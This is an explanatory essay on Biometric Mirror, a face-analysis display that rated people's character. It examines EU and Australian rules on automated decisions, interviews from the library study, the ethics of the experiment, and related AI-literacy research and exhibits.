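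The Act instead classes software for hiring and university admissions as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. These duties will now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most high-risk systems, but that right depends on the classification, so the applicant may have to wait for it too.

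The amendment added two bans from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns judging faces. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This change matters more for dataset bias, because a developer has to know which faces are Middle Eastern to check whether a model fails on them.

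The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the delay did not affect the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These include telling people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, so the duties could apply to the shopping centres in the article that analyse customers' faces for advertising.

Australia has chosen a lighter rule. The privacy regulator's *Consultation on guidance for transparency in automated decision making* says that from 10 December 2026, organisations under the federal Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies certain automated decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, lists what the policy must contain: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of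 decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they do something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. An employer could not avoid the duty just by having a manager approve the software's shortlist. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty also covers new decisions made with old data, so an employer could not avoid it by using photos collected earlier.

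The federal Act generally leaves out state agencies and most public universities, and these would run many of the systems in the article's examples.

| Case | EU AI Act | Australian disclosure duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera wrongly detects speeding | No specific ban | Not for a state road authority |
| Handshake taken for a drug deal | No specific ban | Not for state police; possibly for a private company |
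| Resemblance to a wanted criminal | Limits on live face searches by police; more rules from December 2027 | Not for state police |
| Wrongful university rejection | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Not for most public universities |
| "Introverted" applicant | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes, if the Privacy Act covers the agency or employer |
| "Aggressive" person monitored by police | Banned if police predict crime from personality alone | Not for state police |

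Even where the Australian duty applies, the applicant could learn only that the agency uses photos to assess candidates, not what her rating was or why it counted against her. The review that led to the duty also proposed a right to ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision was made, but Parliament left that right out of the 2024 amendments.

### Is disclosure enough?

Requiring only disclosure is a defensible policy. Discrimination law already applies whatever tool an employer uses, so an employer that rejects people because of their race cannot excuse itself by blaming the software. Disclosure helps journalists, unions and regulators see where to look, and it does not restrict harmless uses. Lawmakers who ban particular inferences have to guess which ones will matter, and the EU's list covers nervousness but omits introversion.

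The law in Victoria, where Biometric Mirror was shown, gives this view unusually strong support. The state's Equal Opportunity Act 2010 forbids employment discrimination based on "physical features", which include bodily characteristics. An applicant could argue that using a rating computed from her face is discrimination of this kind. She might not have to prove anything about introversion, which discrimination law does not normally protect.

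The applicant would still have to find out that a face rating had played a part. A privacy policy that mentions photos and hiring might give her a reason to ask, if she read it. To show that the software disadvantages a whole group, she would also need other applicants' results, which the policy does not have to include. In its submission *ADM Transparency Obligation*, the Law Council of Australia, the country's peak body for lawyers, favours rules that give people a broad understanding of how automated systems produce government decisions.

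Disclosure and discrimination law probably suit errors that people can recognise once they know where to look, such as a false match or a wrong record. They suit face ratings less well, because the applicant has to discover the rating and then find evidence against it. A rule requiring employers to show that a rating predicts job performance before using it would shift the work of finding evidence to the employer, who has the data.

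## What people understood when the machine judged them

Wouters and Vetere wrote in The Conversation that there was "an urgent need for the public to be involved in the debate". Wouters told Digital Trends that ethicists, academics and technologists were leading most of the discussion. In The Conversation, he and Vetere also described Biometric Mirror as a way to learn how people's attitudes change as they see more of their own data, using interviews to bring out their concerns. The team interviewed people, but the 2019 paper does not measure how their attitudes changed.

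### Fifty days beside a library

Wouters and colleagues logged 798 interactions in 50 days. During the first 21 days, three researchers spent a total of 51 hours at the display, watching people use it and interviewing 40 of them afterwards. In interviews of about six minutes each, they asked how accurate the ratings seemed and what people thought about the ethics of facial analysis.

After a user raised a hand to take part, the colourful opening screen changed to plain text in white and blue, which the team designed to look like the hidden workings of a computer system. The user's face stayed on the left while ratings appeared one by one on the right, until the speculative scenario came up or the user quit by covering their eyes.

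People stayed to the end in 653 interactions (82%). Of the 145 that ended early, 77 ended at age, the first rating to appear, and 13 at attractiveness. The logs don't show why these people left. Some may have disliked what they saw, and others may just have had a class to get to. The logs also list 400 female and 398 male users, but those labels are the software's estimates.

### Mostly policing

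Most interviewees knew of facial analysis only in security and policing, and many did not distinguish it from facial recognition. One thought the technology was "mostly facial recognition and just being able to find people". Interviewees were generally comfortable with its use in security and policing because they thought it made the public safer.

The interviewees became worried about profiling only when the researchers told them, at the end of the interview, that shops and recruiters used similar technology. This weakens the case that the display itself raised awareness, since about 95% of interactions ended without an interview.

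The speculative scenario helped people imagine how such judgments could affect their own lives. One participant worried about an immigration officer thinking they were aggressive, and another imagined losing a job offer for the same reason. But most participants did not know which of these uses already existed.

### Good and bad reasons for doubt

Most participants did not believe the personality ratings, usually because they clashed with how participants saw themselves. A man rated low for responsibility objected that he had cared for his disabled brother. Participants most often lost trust when the software got their race wrong, which was likely because the training photos were mostly of white people. Wouters told Digital Trends that the software might label an Asian student as Hispanic, or an Indigenous Australian as African.

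These reactions are sensible, but they only help users notice ratings that look wrong. A user whose race the software identified correctly and whom it rated as kind had little reason to be suspicious, although the kindness rating had no better basis than the others. A company could reduce the race errors by training on more varied photos. Users would then lose the clue that most often showed them Biometric Mirror was unreliable, and its judgements of character could be just as bad as before.

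Several participants believed the ratings. One said the result must be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". Another debated aloud whether they were an introvert, first denying it and then saying "I mean, I am, it depends".

Wouters and colleagues concluded that people misunderstand how objective algorithms are, and called for public campaigns to explain crowd-sourcing and machine learning. Their own design probably contributed to this misunderstanding. The screen didn't explain where the ratings came from, so users had to guess. One thought the software was reading small movements around the eyes and lips. The interviews therefore can't show how many users who believed the ratings would have changed their minds after a one-sentence explanation.

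### Laughter and worry

Users laughed at their own results and each other's, and often photographed them to share, although the team had feared that harsh ratings would upset people. One user described "a computer gone rogue, insulting people". Two-thirds of the interactions involved groups of two or more, which may explain some of the laughter and may also have made it harder for anyone to admit to being hurt.

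The same display led people to imagine serious harm. One participant pictured someone with a "suspicious" face being nervous about buying a pressure cooker, which bombers have used to make explosives. A participant who worked in welfare thought computers should not be involved in welfare decisions, because they miss subtleties that come up in conversation. Another would accept judging personality from appearance if it were reliable, but otherwise thought it would "just encourage prejudice".

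### Notices, consent and correction

Participants wanted signs at doors and beside cameras explaining what a system records, how it processes the data and why. One suggested a phone app that would let people review and amend their data. People would see a sign at the door before the camera recorded them, but they may not see the privacy-policy entry that Australia is about to require until afterward. Amending data could correct a wrong age or race, but not a rating for weirdness.

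Users liked being asked for consent more than once, and several contrasted this with ordinary surveillance. One pointed out that the only way to opt out of cameras in a shopping mall was to stay out of the mall.

Even this careful procedure let bystanders interfere. One ended a user's session by putting her hand in front of the user's face. Wouters and colleagues realised that a bystander could also raise a hand to consent on someone else's behalf, and named the problem "interaction hijacking".

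Someone on Twitter wrote 25 short scenarios in which covering the eyes, or "wiping", had become the standard way to refuse surveillance. In one, researchers claim to have found a link between how people wipe and whether they are gay. The joke illustrates a real problem with consent by gesture, which is that a camera has to watch people to see them refuse.

### Headlines and business enquiries

During the 50 days, online outlets in 20 countries published 155 articles about the project, and people posted 2,588 related messages on social media. A media metrics company estimated the readership at close to 204 million. Such figures usually reflect the size of each outlet's audience, so far fewer people probably read about Biometric Mirror, and nobody knows what they understood from it.

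Some overseas reports left out the project's ethical purpose, but some international coverage was good. The World Economic Forum's *This AI judges you based on the biases we've instilled it with* (2018) explained that if most raters found bearded people less trustworthy, the software's judgement of bearded users would reflect that.

Besides the three recruitment companies interested in collaborating, an overseas supplier of face recognition wanted to add Biometric Mirror to its products. Wouters and colleagues think the uneven reporting explains some of this confusion. It may well do, but a company could also have understood the warning and wanted the software anyway. They note that some recruitment firms were already analysing video interviews for signs of personality. The project was meant to show how easily someone could build such a system, but it also publicised the fact that a university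 had built one.

### What 40 short interviews can support

The interviews are good evidence that certain misunderstandings exist, but they don't reliably indicate how common these are, because the sample came from one campus and the paper mostly uses "most" or "several" instead of counts. They also can't show that Biometric Mirror changed anyone's understanding, because the team did not question people beforehand and had no comparison group, such as people who read a leaflet or saw nothing.

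Wouters and colleagues had expected objections to the two-option gender label and received none. They suggest that the display may have put off the people whom profiling most often harms, because it resembled a harmful surveillance system. If so, the cheerful mood came disproportionately from people with less to fear. The researchers also believe that reactions would have been stronger in a city centre or a transport hub, but they did not test this.

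### Do such exhibits teach people about AI?

Later experiments show why a comparison group matters. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) assigned 605 American adults to an interactive online lesson about AI, a plain-text version of it, or no lesson. The topic closest to Biometric Mirror was how the choices behind a dataset shape an AI's answers. On that topic, the interactive group's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and the group with no lesson rose from 0.46 to 0.58, so most of the improvement probably did not come from the lesson.

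After adjusting for starting scores, the interactive group did not score significantly higher than either of the other groups across all four topics. On questions about AI topics it had not studied, it did better than the no-lesson group, but not significantly better than the group that had read the text. Zhao and colleagues measured only short-term learning. Their results raise the possibility that Wouters and Vetere's article taught its readers as much as the display taught its users.

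Pictures may still be quicker. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) had an image generator draw many versions of figures such as "a doctor" and "a felon", then blended each set into a single typical face. They showed 291 Americans either these portraits or a table of data. Both groups recognised the bias about equally well and trusted AI less afterwards, but people spent 32% less time on the portraits. That is an advantage for a display that people pass on their way to a library. Lower trust is only a rough sign of understanding, though, since a person can distrust AI without knowing where its biases come from.

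Darabipourshiraz, Rollins and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Museum Exhibit Prototypes to Foster Middle Schoolers’ AI Literacy*, found only a few earlier studies of what visitors learn from AI exhibits. They tested three prototypes with 29 children aged 10 to 14. In one, children trained an image classifier by assembling toy pizzas and sandwiches as examples. Of the 24 children interviewed about it, 17 understood that their examples affected the AI, but only four understood that it learned patterns from those examples.

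The children also had trouble applying the lesson to faces. When the researchers asked what might go wrong with an AI trained on the faces of friends and family, the children averaged 0.88 out of 3, compared with about 1.4 on questions that tested the same idea with pizzas and sandwiches.

The children best remembered the part they had done with their hands. They spent over three minutes building the dataset and less than 50 seconds watching the results, and most could name only the dataset stage when asked how to train the computer. Biometric Mirror gave its users no part in making the labels. It let them feel what being judged is like, and they talked about that in the interviews. Adults may be different from children, but visitors might have learned more about where the ratings came from if they had first rated a few strangers' photos themselves.

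Other projects are at an earlier stage. *AI Exploratorium*, by Maljur, Novak and colleagues, reports encouraging preliminary findings from a 2025 pilot for high-school students, which included a challenge about public surveillance. CAIS, a German research centre, ran an online experiment in 2024 and a museum field study in 2025 on whether critical messages or everyday examples change visitors' attitudes to AI. The installation closest to Biometric Mirror appears in Shen's *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (2026), which describes a screen that turns facial movements into emotions and verdicts of "compliance" but analyses no audience responses.

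### Was it worth the risk of upsetting people?

Wouters and colleagues took the danger of misjudging people seriously. Users could leave at any time, which erased their information, and a printed sheet beside the screen listed contact details for the university's counselling service. The scenarios began with "imagine that" so nobody would think their data had really gone to the police.

Some of the protections were weaker than they sound. The debriefing text appeared when a user covered their eyes or walked away, so anyone who left upset probably didn't see it. The team had softened the label "emotional instability", but Computerworld quoted a scenario that began, "you also seem very emotionally unstable".

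No user raised a concern through any of the channels the team had advertised. That is somewhat reassuring, but researchers were present for at most 51 of the about 650 hours the space was open (13 hours a day for 50 days). A person who felt humiliated might not have wanted to email a stranger about it. Wouters and colleagues admit that they could not follow up with everyone and may not have fully understood the risk to vulnerable people. They leave open how far researchers should go in provoking people.

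The experiment seems defensible for most users because it was short and voluntary, and a harsh personal rating gave them something definite to dispute. It is harder to defend for people who believed their ratings, because it could leave them with a false idea about themselves. Explaining at the end of every full session where the ratings came from would have reduced that risk without making the experiment much less realistic, since users had already reacted by then.

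### Later showings and a game

*New Insights on AI and Amazing Public and Media Engagement* (Balaniuk, 2020) lists later appearances at Science Gallery Dublin, a design museum in the Netherlands, a law and development conference in Washington and a World Economic Forum meeting in China. It counts articles and messages but does not measure what visitors learned.

In Adelaide, MOD. gave visitors more help than the Melbourne screen had. It explained in its exhibit text where the ratings came from and asked why anyone should believe an AI that calls them calm. Interviewing visitors there and comparing them with the Melbourne users could have given some idea of whether an explanation makes people less ready to believe the AI.

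Wouters also adapted the idea for a game, without Vetere. *What if Melbourne was a giant Dungeons and Dragons game?* (Rogerson and Wouters, 2021) describes Biometric DnD, which turned a photo of a player's face into a character for the fantasy role-playing game. People generated more than 25,000 characters in just under a week, over 30 times the number of interactions logged in 50 days at the library.

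More than a quarter of the characters were "Chaotic Evil Barbarians". An even spread across the game's nine moral alignments would have put only 11% of characters in each, before dividing them into classes such as Barbarian or Wizard. The Barbarians tended to be young and bearded because the software rated such faces as aggressive. It gave high intelligence scores to faces with smiles or glasses. Being called a Barbarian in a game is much less hurtful than being called emotionally unstable.

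Rogerson and Wouters argue that the game let people explore ethical questions without "having to understand the full technical, legal and social context". That makes it easier to join in, but the library interviews suggest a drawback. The participant who trusted the ratings because a computer had made them lacked this kind of technical knowledge.

In December 2021 Wouters demonstrated an online version of Biometric Mirror in a University of Technology Sydney (UTS) webinar. It rated him "average" for aggressiveness, and he said he didn't know what that meant. He said that after three or four years of running the study he had found that "everybody has an opinion about this technology". Both he and the host called Biometric Mirror facial recognition, but Duncan Anderson, an official from the New South Wales Police Force, pointed out that classifying a face is different from recognising one.
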